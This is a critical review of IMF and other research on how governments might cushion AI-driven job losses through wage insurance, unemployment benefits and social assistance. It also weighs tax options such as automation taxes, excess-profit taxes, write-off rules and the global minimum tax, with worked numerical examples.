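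### Does wage insurance get people back to work?

Brollo and colleagues suggested that governments consider wage insurance, and the best American evidence on it is encouraging. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) followed 76,500 people who lost their jobs at about 1,000 firms. These workers or their representatives had sought help from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lose work because of international trade. Those aged 50 or over could receive wage insurance, which paid up to half the drop in their wages for up to two years. Younger workers had to take training to get support. The study therefore compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under.

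Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment just above the cutoff. To remove this effect, the economists made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had rejected. For example, if employment were 6 percentage points higher just above 50 in the approved group but 3 points lower in the rejected group, the estimated effect of wage insurance would be 9 points.

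Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers who just missed qualifying, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the new jobs paid less, or that wage insurance moved people into growing industries, as its supporters had hoped. It also saved the government money, because lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue more than covered the payments.

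This is good evidence against the critics Solon and Gramm, who argue that past efforts to help people change jobs did little for them and raised costs for society. But a national scheme for workers displaced by AI might work less well. The estimates apply to people who lost their jobs at around 50, and a 24-year-old has a lower wage to insure. Also, if millions of people had wage insurance, they would compete for the same vacancies.

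Small rules can also matter a lot. A Canadian scheme covered 75 percent of the wage gap but had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Over 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took more than 26 weeks. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few took part.

### Robots in more and less generous states

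For unemployment insurance, the fiscal note relies on evidence from industrial robots. Brollo (2024), in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*, compared American commuting zones between 2000 and 2007. There were too few robots in the 1990s for a useful comparison, and the financial crisis disrupted benefit rules after 2007. In simplified form, the equation is

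Δ*Y* = β × *Robots* + δ × *Generous* + α × (*Robots* × *Generous*) + *controls* + *error*.

*Y* is the share of people with a job or the logarithm of the average hourly wage, and *Robots* is the rise in robots per thousand workers. *Generous* is 1 if the state's unemployment insurance was more generous than the median and 0 otherwise. The effect of one more robot per thousand workers is β in less generous states and β + α in generous ones. The study uses the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe as an instrument, because local events in a state such as Ohio can't have caused it.

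One more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase over the period, lowered the share of people with a job by about 0.6 percentage points and wages by about 0.8 percent, relative to other zones. Employment fell by a similar amount in both groups of states, but the wage loss was about two-thirds smaller in the generous ones. If both groups had equal weight in the 0.8 percent average, wages would have fallen by 1.2 percent in less generous states and 0.4 percent in generous ones, or 24 cents and 8 cents on a wage of $20 an hour.

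Brollo suggests that better benefits gave people time to find jobs that suited their skills. That's plausible, but the study doesn't measure how well people's jobs suited them. The evidence on wage insurance also gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since people who went back to work sooner didn't earn less as a result.

Another explanation is that generous benefits led the least productive workers to stop looking for work. Average wages would then hold up better because fewer low-paid people were working. Brollo replies that in that case employment would also have fallen more in generous states, and it didn't. This answers that objection well, but it works less well against other differences between states, such as stronger unions or higher minimum wages, which might protect pay without much effect on the number of jobs. The results hold when the regressions allow each state its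 own trend, but this doesn't remove differences in how states respond to robots.

The study measures generosity as the highest weekly benefit multiplied by the maximum number of weeks. Since that maximum was about 26 weeks in most states, nearly all the variation came from the weekly amount. The result therefore provides little evidence for the fiscal note's suggestion of paying benefits for longer.

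Social assistance did more than unemployment insurance to limit poverty. One more robot per thousand workers raised the local poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points; the national rate was 11.3 percent in 2000. Most of this increase disappeared where the main cash programme for poor families was more generous, but generous unemployment insurance didn't prevent it. This makes sense, because unemployment benefits are temporary and can't do much for people who are still poor years later.

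Benefits protected wages most for workers without a college degree. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI will more often have degrees and savings, so the same benefits may make less difference to the jobs they accept.

### A simulated wave of automation

To look beyond robots, Brollo and colleagues built a model of a typical advanced economy. It has three kinds of household: owners of firms, workers with jobs and workers without. Two sectors employ people and use both ordinary capital, such as buildings, and *automated capital*, such as software that can replace workers. Unemployed people can look for work in either sector, but those who change sectors may be out of work for a long time because firms have to retrain them.

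The model combines workers and automated capital in each sector as

*v* = [*s*^(1/η) × *n*^((η−1)/η) + (1 − *s*)^(1/η) × (*A* × *m*)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1)).

Here *n* is the number of workers, *m* the amount of automated capital, *A* its productivity and *s* the weight of labour. The economists set η, which measures how easily firms can substitute between workers and automated capital, to 2.5. This means that if automation becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 2.5 percent more of it per worker.

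They then made automated capital four times as productive in one of the two sectors. Employment there falls by 20 percent over about 15 years, while wages in the economy rise by about 15 percent. Unemployment rises during the transition but ends below its starting level, because the other sector needs more people.

The economists chose the size of the shock to produce the 20 percent figure, so it isn't a prediction. They based it on a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030. McKinsey's figure includes hours saved by people who keep their jobs but spend less time on some tasks, whereas in the model all the lost hours come from lost jobs.

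The happy ending also depends on an assumption about how the two sectors fit together. The economy's final output is proportional to

√(*y*₁ × *y*₂),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are what the two sectors produce. With this formula, each sector always receives half of all spending. If the automated sector produces 50 percent more, total output rises by about 22 percent (√1.5 ≈ 1.22), and so does the income of the other sector, even if it produces exactly what it did before. It can then afford to hire more people at higher pay. The economists report similar results with a slightly different formula, but that version makes the sectors even harder to substitute for each other, which if anything helps the sector without automation. The model has no scenario in which AI transforms both sectors at once and displaced workers have nowhere to go.

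#### Why the timing of benefits matters

Benefits in the model start at 50 percent of the previous wage. Brollo and colleagues tried two ways of raising them:

- A permanent increase of 1 percentage point, to 51 percent.
- A temporary increase that begins when unemployment is more than 1 point above normal. The benefit then rises by 0.6 points for each point of extra unemployment in the previous quarter.

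If unemployment rose from the model's normal rate of 7 percent to 9 percent, the temporary rule would add 1.2 points (0.6 × 2). The note's annex lists 0.4 instead of 0.6, which would make the increase 0.8 points. For a clerk who used to earn $900 a week, the permanent increase is worth $9 a week and the temporary increase of 1.2 points about $11.

Permanent and temporary increases in unemployment benefits both help unemployed people keep up their spending, but the permanent increase also raises unemployment in the long run. Higher benefits make finding work less urgent and let workers hold out for higher pay, so firms gain less from each hire and advertise fewer jobs. Taxes on wages also have to cover the cost permanently. The temporary increase starts when jobs are scarce and ends when they return. It also reassures people who still have jobs, many of whom would otherwise save more in case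 they lost them. The resulting drop in spending would put others out of work. The temporary increase did best for overall welfare.

This is a reasonable argument for benefits that respond to the economy, but the simulation compares very small changes, so it is little help in deciding whether to raise benefits from 50 to 70 percent of wages. Benefits in the model's equations also never run out, so the model can't show how many weeks of benefits a real system should pay.

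The trigger could be a more serious problem in practice, because it depends on total unemployment. American white-collar employment has been falling even though total employment has grown. If other industries keep hiring, a clerk could lose her job to AI and find no similar work, yet total unemployment might never rise enough to raise her benefits. A government could use unemployment by region or occupation instead, though it would need good data and a rule for people who change occupations.

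#### Adding training and job-search help

The economists then added active labour market policies, which help people find work through training, job-search support or hiring subsidies. In the model, these policies reduce the cost to a firm of hiring someone from the other sector. Suppose a new employee brings in $1,000 a week and earns $900, but retraining her costs the firm the equivalent of $135 a week at first, so the firm loses $35 a week. If the government pays half the retraining cost, the firm gains $32.50 a week and has a reason to hire her sooner.

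With both policies, unemployment rises less than with benefits alone, wages fall less during the transition, and workers move to the other sector faster. Slides by Dabla-Norris, a co-author of the note, present the smaller surge in unemployment as a main benefit of the combination. But this result follows largely from the assumption that public money reliably makes displaced workers cheaper to hire. In trials, training programmes have ranged from very good to nearly useless.

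The economists also simulated a shock about half as large and found the same general pattern, with an easier transition. Output still rises by about 17 percent in that simulation, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only 1 to 2 percent over ten years. If AI replaced many workers but raised output that little, there would be much less new income to create jobs elsewhere or pay for benefits.

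### Do the IMF's two findings on unemployment insurance conflict?

In January 2026, Jaumotte and colleagues reported that places with more generous unemployment insurance had smaller employment gains from new skills. This looks like bad news for the 2024 finding that generous benefits didn't harm employment. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Brollo | Jaumotte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
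| Period | 2000–07 | 2013–23 |
| Technology | Industrial robots | New skills, most of them unrelated to AI |
| Average effect on local jobs | Loss | Gain |
| Measure of employment | Share of people with a job | Number of people with a job |
| Where benefits were generous | Same job loss, smaller wage loss | Smaller job gain |

Both results could be right. Good benefits may let people wait for a better offer when firms are hiring, so vacancies stay open longer. That effect may be weaker when robots have just replaced half a factory's staff, because there are fewer vacancies to turn down.

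The measure of employment could also explain the difference. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 residents, 600 of them with jobs. Fifty people move to the region with low benefits and ten to the region with high benefits, and 60 percent of the newcomers work. The number of jobs grows by 5 percent in the low-benefit region and 1 percent in the high-benefit region, but the share of people with a job stays at 60 percent in both. A study that counts jobs would find a smaller gain where benefits are generous, even though benefits discouraged nobody from working. This is a real possibility because the new-skills study found large effects on population. Massachusetts, for instance, has generous benefits and expensive housing, while Florida has low benefits and has attracted many newcomers.

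This comparison, like the one for building rules, can't isolate the effect of the policy. Jaumotte and colleagues nevertheless concluded that governments should link benefits to effective retraining, and they also recommended stronger unemployment insurance. The insurance recommendation is consistent with the smaller job gains, since insurance can be worth having even if it slows hiring a little. But the smaller gains don't show that retraining would solve the problem.

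An opinion article in Newsday sets out both sides of a long-running argument about income support and incentives: any payment to people out of work gives them some reason to stay out of work, but it also keeps them looking for jobs when they might otherwise give up and move to disability benefits, which cost more. Neither IMF study settles which effect would be larger for people who lose their jobs to AI. A more useful test would compare what happened to automatable occupations in states with more and less generous benefits after employers started asking for AI skills. The January note has the data for this comparison but doesn't report it.

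### Why not pay everyone?

In 2024, Brollo and colleagues considered unconditional payments to everyone, whatever their income or employment. Such payments would reach well-paid workers harmed by AI whom means-tested programmes would exclude, but at a high cost. They decided against the payments for the time being because AI hadn't caused widespread job losses and existing programmes in most advanced economies protected people better for less money.

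How much a government saves by paying only people who have lost their jobs, instead of everyone, depends on how many have lost them. In a country with 100 adults, paying everyone $1,000 a month costs $100,000 a month. If five of them have lost their jobs, paying only those five costs $5,000. If 50 have, the targeted scheme costs $50,000, so paying everyone costs only twice as much and avoids having to decide who qualifies.

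The economists wrote that if AI made human work increasingly unnecessary, governments would need to share the gains more widely through unconditional payments, and should consider how to design and deliver them. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* stresses that insurance would also come under strain in that future. If 95 workers support five unemployed people on $450 a week, each worker pays about $24 a week, but if 80 workers support 20, each pays $112.50.

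Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would give people "room to adapt, learn new skills, care for family", according to *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement*, which describes payments to people whose jobs AI replaces. The plan may therefore be narrower than a universal income. The argument for either is that people with cash can decide whether to retrain, move or look after a parent, while a training voucher is only useful if the government has chosen the right courses.

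Another common reply is that the headline cost is misleading, because a government can recover the payment from high earners through tax. A surgeon who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax adds nothing to the net cost. That is true, but tax rates still have to rise, which can discourage work. For now, the 2024 argument is fairly convincing for advanced economies, since total employment shows no clear damage from AI. It's less convincing for young people whom insurance excludes, and for countries with barely any existing programmes.

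### Workers without formal jobs

Almost half of unemployed people in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, but Brollo and colleagues report that very few do in most emerging and developing economies. A man who repairs phones at a market stall, for example, has no employer to pay contributions and no dismissal letter to show an official. If customers start asking a chatbot how to fix their phones, he may lose half his income without becoming unemployed.

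Governments in these countries therefore rely mostly on social assistance. Digital registers and mobile payments can help them reach many people quickly, but they still have to balance covering everyone who needs help against keeping the cost down. If a scheme pays everyone in a poor district, some of the money goes to better-off residents, while checking incomes will miss people whose earnings nobody records.

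The economists also ran their model for poorer countries, with a smaller and slower shock but less money to respond. Each dollar of support may do more good there, because people have less saved and find it harder to borrow. In the simulation, countries that offered more support, and started training and job-search help after two and a half years instead of five, had a much easier transition. But both versions of the simulation include unemployment insurance, which few workers in these countries could claim, so the results are better evidence for acting early than for any particular scheme.

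The economists also recommend making some social assistance conditional on taking part in training or job-search help. This could work in a city with plenty of formal jobs, but it might only add travel and paperwork in a town where nearly everyone works informally.

### What governments offered in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly offered training rather than income to workers affected by AI. In 2026, a British MP asked how the government was preparing job coaches to help people at risk from AI. In its answer of 1 September, recorded in UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), the government promised ordinary work-coach support, free AI courses and £187 million for digital and AI learning. It didn't mention any special payment, though the question hadn't asked about one.

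GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six US bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly addressed AI's effects on jobs, and they concentrated on collecting data and supporting training. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) described a Democratic proposal to authorise up to $90 million in Labor Department grants for the workers most affected. The full amount would come to about $129 for each of the 700,000 white-collar jobs lost since April 2023.

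Later proposals went further:

- Senator Brian Schatz drafted a bill to give displaced workers income support and health coverage while they retrain, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*.
- A House bill would spend more on creating jobs, for example in housing construction and child care, as unemployment rises, Fortune (2026) reported. Like the IMF's temporary benefit, it would respond only weakly if AI hurt office workers while total unemployment stayed low.
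- The think tank Third Way called for a major upgrade of unemployment insurance.
- Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, returned to the subject ten years after his wage insurance proposal.

Outside government, RAISE US started with more than $500 million to help workers in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US would focus on education and training but was also exploring tax changes and other incentives to keep people in work.

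Any scheme reserved for workers who lose their jobs to AI also needs a way to identify them. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If a bank closes a call centre after buying a chatbot, losing customers and opening an office in Manila, officials could argue for months about which of the three caused a particular worker to lose her job. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because she can claim it whichever of the three was responsible.

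## Taxes and the sharing of the gains from AI

Governments pay for unemployment benefits and retraining largely out of taxes on work. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). When software replaces a clerk, the government loses her income tax and payroll contributions just as it starts paying her benefits. Her employer's profit may rise, but advanced economies on average tax profits more lightly than wages.

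Georgieva returned to this problem several times in October 2026. In Bangkok, according to Fore, she said that major disruption to jobs would reduce spending and therefore tax revenue. Three days later, she wrote that AI may raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". She added that governments already have high debts and face hard choices. *IMF boss issues warning on 'tax erosion' from AI* (Alencar, 2026) reported her concern that tax systems may be ill-prepared for the loss of workers' income.

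### When would AI shrink tax revenue?

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, such as shareholders. It has fallen in most advanced economies since the 1980s. Brollo and colleagues found that these countries taxed labour and capital at similar average rates in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher. In the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada, taxes on capital fell significantly. In France and Italy, the gap grew mainly because taxes on labour rose.

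Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion, and its government takes 30 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income:

| Billions of dollars | Labour income | Capital income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 600 | 400 | 260 |
| Labour share falls by 5 points | 550 | 450 | 255 |
| Same fall, but the economy grows by 10 percent | 605 | 495 | 281 |
| Same fall and growth, but the government collects only 5 percent of the extra capital income | 605 | 495 | 266 |

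In the milder of the two waves of automation that Brollo and colleagues simulated, the labour share falls by 5 percentage points. Here, a fall of that size costs the government 2 percent of its revenue, which economic growth of 2 percent would make up for. With growth of 10 percent, the labour share would have to fall from 60 to 36 percent before revenue fell. But if the government collects only 5 percent of the extra capital income, revenue would start to fall once the labour share reached 53 percent. The risk to revenue therefore depends less on the average gap between the tax rates on labour and capital than on how much governments collect from the new profits.

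The United States may not collect much tax on companies' gains from AI. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026) reported that American companies' pre-tax earnings had grown by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, that increase would bring in about $250 billion. But Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, that put the effective rate at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 for Meta, 2.4 for Microsoft and 1.4 for Amazon. At Microsoft's rate, the increase would bring in only $29 billion. Most companies pay a higher rate than these four, and some of the tax they avoid is only postponed, because a firm that deducts the cost of its servers this year can't deduct it again later.

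The 10-point gap also depends on which taxes one counts. Brollo and colleagues left out property and wealth taxes because they wanted to measure the taxes that affect a firm's decision to automate. Including them would make capital look more heavily taxed. They also left out consumption taxes, which shareholders pay when they spend their dividends.

In emerging and developing economies, governments on average tax capital income more than labour income, because income tax reaches fewer workers and corporate tax matters more. A shift from wages to profits could therefore raise revenue there if the profits stayed in the country, but they may go abroad. If a call centre in Manila replaces $1 million of wages with a $300,000 subscription to an American chatbot, the Philippines loses the tax on the wages, and $300,000 leaves the country. The remaining $700,000 may go to the call centre's owner,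 or to foreign clients who now pay less. According to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews, one concern in a debate about taxing AI at the October meetings was that big technology companies' profits are concentrated in a few countries.

In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, IMF staff (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarised a workshop at which economists and technology experts compared two five-year scenarios, one with slow, uneven adoption and one with "runaway diffusion", in which AI spreads much faster than expected. The participants expected labour tax revenue to shrink and social spending to rise, with more early job losses in the faster scenario. If investors expect AI to bring very fast growth, interest rates may also rise before the growth arrives, and governments with large debts would pay more interest while their revenue is still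 weak. The participants found little sign of this in current rates, though.

### How write-offs favour software

A tax system can also encourage firms to automate in the first place. To measure this, Brollo and colleagues used the *marginal effective tax rate* (METR), which is the share of the pre-tax return on a barely worthwhile investment that tax takes:

METR = (*p* − *r*) / *p*

Here *r* is the return investors need after tax, and *p* is the return the investment must earn before tax to provide it. If investors need 5 percent and the investment has to earn 6.25 percent, the METR is (6.25 − 5) / 6.25, or 20 percent.

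The marginal effective tax rate (METR) depends on both the tax rate and when a firm can deduct its spending. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for software that lasts a year, the corporate tax rate is 20 percent, and its investors require a 5 percent return.

- If the firm deducts the cost at the end of the year, when the software is worn out, the software must earn $1,062.50. The firm pays $12.50 in tax on the profit of $62.50 and has $1,050 left. The METR is 20 percent.
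- If it deducts the cost immediately, it saves $200 in tax on its other profits, so the software really costs it $800. The software now has to earn only $1,050, because $840 remains after tax, which is $800 plus 5 percent. The METR is zero.

If the software would save the firm $1,055 in clerks' wages, the firm would buy it under the second rule but not under the first.

Borrowing increases the advantage. If the firm borrows the $800 at 5 percent and can also deduct the interest, the software has to earn only $1,040. The METR is then −25 percent, so the tax system is subsidising the purchase. The IMF calculates its figures on the assumption that shareholders provide the money, so they leave out this effect.

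Brollo and colleagues compared marginal effective tax rates (METRs) for different kinds of assets, using buildings as the benchmark. By this measure, a country encourages automation if it taxes software less than buildings, because studies generally find that software replaces workers. One estimate they cite implies that when software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.7 percent more of it per worker. Computer hardware has more mixed effects, helping high-skilled workers but replacing low-skilled ones.

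They named six economies whose tax systems tend to favour bought software and computer hardware: Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong. Most others, especially developing economies, tax these assets more heavily than buildings. That works like a mild tax on automation, which may protect some jobs but can also slow the spread of useful technology. Almost all economies tax patents and other bought intellectual property favourably.

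A country could tax software and buildings equally, however, and still encourage firms to replace people, because a clerk's job depends on the cost of software relative to the cost of employing her. Firms can already deduct wages immediately, so an immediate write-off for software only treats the two the same under the corporate tax. Payroll taxes create the stronger bias. If an employer has to pay a 10 percent payroll tax, a clerk who earns $1,000 costs $1,100, and the firm saves money by replacing her with software that costs $1,050.

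Many employers also rent AI by the month instead of buying it. They can already deduct the subscription immediately, so write-offs for bought software don't directly affect them. The companies that build data centres benefit much more, and may pass some of the saving on to their customers.

#### American write-offs since 2025

In their 2024 note, Brollo and colleagues expected the full American write-off, which began in 2018, to expire by 2026. It shrank in steps from 2023, but the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 permanently restored it for most equipment and purchased software. The law also lets firms immediately write off some new factory buildings, but not offices. So one of the tax biases that Brollo and colleagues wanted governments to reconsider is now permanent in the country with the largest AI companies.

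Ramzanali counts this write-off, known in American law as bonus depreciation, among the tax rules that help fund the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. Supporters of the write-off argued that making it permanent would help firms plan, because the tax treatment of their investments wouldn't keep changing.

#### Did tax cuts lower the labour share?

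Lower corporate taxes may have reduced the labour share a little. In a regression covering 42 economies, Brollo and colleagues found that the labour share falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each point that a country cuts from its corporate tax rate, and by about 0.11 points for each point that it adds to its top rate of personal income tax. Between 2005 and 2018, the average corporate rate in advanced economies fell from 27.7 to 23.9 percent and the average top personal rate rose from 41.9 to 43.7 percent. Together, these changes would have lowered the labour share by

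3.8 × 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.11 ≈ 0.58 percentage points.

That is small compared with the 5 points in the milder simulation, and some of it may reflect only how people report their income. When profits are taxed less than wages, a self-employed consultant has a reason to report her earnings as profit. The labour share then falls and the government loses revenue, although she does the same work for the same money.

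### Should governments tax automation?

The usual economic argument against a robot tax or an AI tax goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should normally raise revenue without distorting how firms produce. Suppose software that costs $900 a week can do the work of a clerk who earns $1,000. A $150 tax on the software would make the firm keep the clerk, which wastes $100 a week if she could do equally valuable work elsewhere. The government would do better to let the firm switch, then tax the gain and use the money to help her.

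But she may not find other work quickly. If she is unemployed for 30 weeks, society loses $30,000 worth of work, and the software has to run for 300 weeks, almost six years, before its savings make up for that. The firm has no reason to consider this loss. Using a model in which workers are slow to find new jobs, the economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued that a robot tax can be worthwhile because it mainly prevents automation that barely saves money. If the software cost $300 a week instead of $900, the firm would buy it despite the tax, and its savings would make up for the lost work in less than a year.

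Two conditions weaken this argument. According to Brollo and colleagues, the model supports a robot tax only if the government can't raise taxes on capital in general relative to taxes on labour. Beraja and Zorzi studied displaced workers who can't borrow to get through a period without work, and found a case for taxing automation during the transition but not in the long run.

Other economists support a tax because it could reduce wage inequality. If robots lower the pay of less-skilled workers and the government has no better way to redistribute income, slowing the adoption of robots can help. Costinot and Werning estimated that the best tax would be 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's price, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. On a $20 monthly chatbot subscription, the same rates would add at most 74 cents, which would affect few employers' decisions. But they also found that the best rate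 is higher for more disruptive technologies.

A tax on AI also might not reduce inequality overall. If it protects middle-skilled office workers, it narrows the gap between them and higher-paid workers but widens the gap between them and lower-paid workers such as cleaners. Thuemmel found that when automation affects middle-skilled workers, the best policy can be either a tax or a subsidy. Prettner and Strulik accept the goal of redistribution but argue that robot taxes reduce growth too much compared with other ways to redistribute.

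### The simulated automation tax

Brollo and colleagues tested a temporary automation tax in the same model they used for unemployment benefits. In the model, the government funds benefits during a wave of automation by taxing either automated capital or wages. The tax on automated capital makes firms replace workers more slowly, so unemployment rises less. But productivity also grows more slowly, and average wages over 15 years are lower than with the tax on wages.

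The automation tax does more harm than good if workers can change sectors fairly easily. When changing sectors is very hard, the tax improves welfare even if the government doesn't care about redistribution, because it prevents some of the damage that firms would otherwise ignore. The economists conclude that the case for taxing generative AI would be stronger if the technology proved more disruptive than earlier automation.

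The simulation compares the tax only with a tax on wages, a weak alternative because it takes money from the workers the government is trying to protect. It doesn't test a general tax on profits, the option the economists recommend. It also assumes that the government knows exactly which capital replaces workers and will end the tax on time.

Bangkokbiznews reported that participants in the October 2026 debate discussed taxing chips, computing power or the use of AI services. Such taxes involve the same trade-off, because they might soften the effect on employment but would delay increases in productivity and wages.

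### Why the IMF economists rejected a special tax

Brollo and colleagues advised against a special tax on generative AI mainly because they doubted that governments could make one work. Officials would have to decide which technology replaces workers, but the same AI model might answer customers in place of a call centre agent and also help a doctor write up her notes. If the tax applied only to the first use, firms would have a strong incentive to describe their software as the second. They could also run the AI in another country, since users rarely know or care where the servers are.

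A tax on layoffs would avoid the problem of defining AI. There is some logic in charging firms that dismiss people, since they impose costs on the benefit system. But firms may hire fewer people if dismissing them later would be expensive. The tax would also miss much of the harm to young people, and could even make it worse, since American firms seem to be cutting junior jobs mainly by hiring less.

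Ramzanali is much more optimistic about what governments can do. His paper lists 34 possible taxes, including taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and layoffs, and notes which ones American politicians have proposed or adopted. He argues that taxes can also limit the power of large companies and make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours. This is a fair reply to the claim that an AI tax is impossible, but the list doesn't show how to tell harmful uses of AI from helpful ones, and he doesn't say which taxes would be best.

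Brollo and colleagues prefer a general carbon tax to deal with the emissions of data centres, and regard a tax on AI or its electricity as a cruder substitute. Either tax could be worthwhile even if AI never replaced any workers.

The IMF's position has changed little since 2024. Mann (2026) reported in November, in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, that the IMF proposes no AI tax but wants tax systems to adapt in case AI shrinks taxable income. Georgieva wrote in October that taxes should not excessively favour or impede automation.

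### Taxing profits and capital gains instead

The main alternative is to tax capital income better, whichever technology it comes from. Capital income is much more concentrated than labour income. In European countries, the top 10 percent of earners get 20 to 30 percent of all labour income, while the top 10 percent of recipients of capital income get 60 to 95 percent of all capital income. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a general tax on capital income would raise more revenue without anyone having to decide what counts as AI.

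Brollo and colleagues recommend four changes:

- a stronger corporate income tax
- an extra tax on excess profits
- higher taxes on capital gains
- better enforcement, including automatic exchange of bank information between countries.

*Excess profits* are what a firm earns beyond the return that investors need. If investors need 5 percent a year, a firm that invests $1 billion has to earn $50 million. If it earns $300 million, its excess profit is $250 million. A tax on the excess should do little to discourage investment, because a project that earns only 5 percent owes nothing. Such a tax suits an industry in which a few dominant firms may earn far more than they need to stay in business.

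Immediate write-offs can achieve something similar. In the software example, the write-off reduced the METR to zero, but the government would still collect tax if the software earned $1,500 instead of $1,050. It would give up $200 at the start, worth $210 a year later, and then collect $300. The $90 difference is 20 percent of the extra $450. A country could therefore remove the bias toward software by giving every asset an immediate write-off, and raise the corporate tax rate to pay for it. Equal treatment matters more than whether the write-offs are generous, although the 2024 note puts more emphasis on reconsidering generous write-offs for software.

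Normal and excess profits are hard to tell apart. If a company spends billions on ten risky projects and only one succeeds, that project's profits have to cover the nine failures. Taxing those profits without deducting the losses will discourage the next attempt. Governments may also have to wait longer than they hope for revenue from AI developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. For now, an excess profits tax would mostly collect money from the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

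Much of the gain from AI has gone to people who own shares. Governments usually tax a capital gain only when the owner sells. A founder whose shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion owes no tax on the gain if she keeps them, and she can borrow against them if she needs cash. If she leaves them to her children, the United States never taxes the $999 million gain as income, because the children's gain is measured from the shares' value when they inherit. Estate tax may still apply.

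According to DevelopmentAid's *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount*, an OECD review found that personal income tax reforms in 2025 generally aimed to make taxes more progressive, through measures such as higher top rates and changes to how capital income is taxed. But higher top rates could widen the gap between taxes on labour and capital if they apply to salaries but not to capital gains.

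Governments could also tax work less. Brollo and colleagues think a general cut would cost too much, but they suggest tax credits for low earners or for employers who create jobs. Firms may exploit the employer credit by relabeling existing positions as new.

### The global minimum tax

If a country raises its corporate tax, companies may move their profits elsewhere. AI companies can do this easily, because their most valuable assets are software and patents, which a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own. In October 2026, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) devoted a chapter to how one country's corporate taxes affect others. According to Anadolu's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*, the chapter found that multinationals, which account for more than 20 percent of world output, move both profits and investment to reduce their tax bills. It also found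 that if a government borrows to pay for a corporate tax cut, it pushes up interest rates worldwide and so reduces investment in other countries.

The global minimum tax is meant to limit this competition. Under an agreement among more than 130 countries, large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent wherever they report their profits. If a company pays only 5 percent in a tax haven, another country can collect the other 10 percent. Brollo and colleagues hoped this would allow governments to reverse some past tax cuts.

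That hope is weaker now, at least for AI, because in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border rules. The exemption covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Countries can still charge their own minimum tax on profits that these companies report within their borders, so a tax haven that adopts one would collect the missing 10 percent. But if the haven has no such tax, other countries can no longer use the cross-border rules to collect the difference from an American group.

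### American proposals to tax AI or own part of it

American politicians have shown more interest in special taxes than the IMF has. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described progressives' plans before the midterm elections, including a tax on data centres' electricity use. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had proposed a fund to help with job losses, financed by taxes on technology companies' profits. Taxing profits is closer to the IMF's approach than taxing the technology itself, though Brollo and colleagues would tax excess profits in every industry.

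The House bill that would create jobs in construction and child care would pay for them by taxing *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models process, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Tokens are easy to count, which avoids arguments about what an AI system is. But the tax would apply the same rate to a doctor's notes and a call centre's chatbot, and the right rate is hard to set while prices are falling. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain advanced models has fallen more than 99 percent. A fixed charge of 10 cents per million tokens adds 1 percent to a price of $10, but doubles the cost once the price has fallen to 10 cents. A charge set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, but would raise less from each token as prices fell.

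Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public part ownership of the biggest AI firms through a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, with the shares going into a public investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). An estimate reported in McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) put the fund's value at about $7 trillion and found that it could pay everyone in the country $1,000 from an initial annual dividend of 5 percent. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public.

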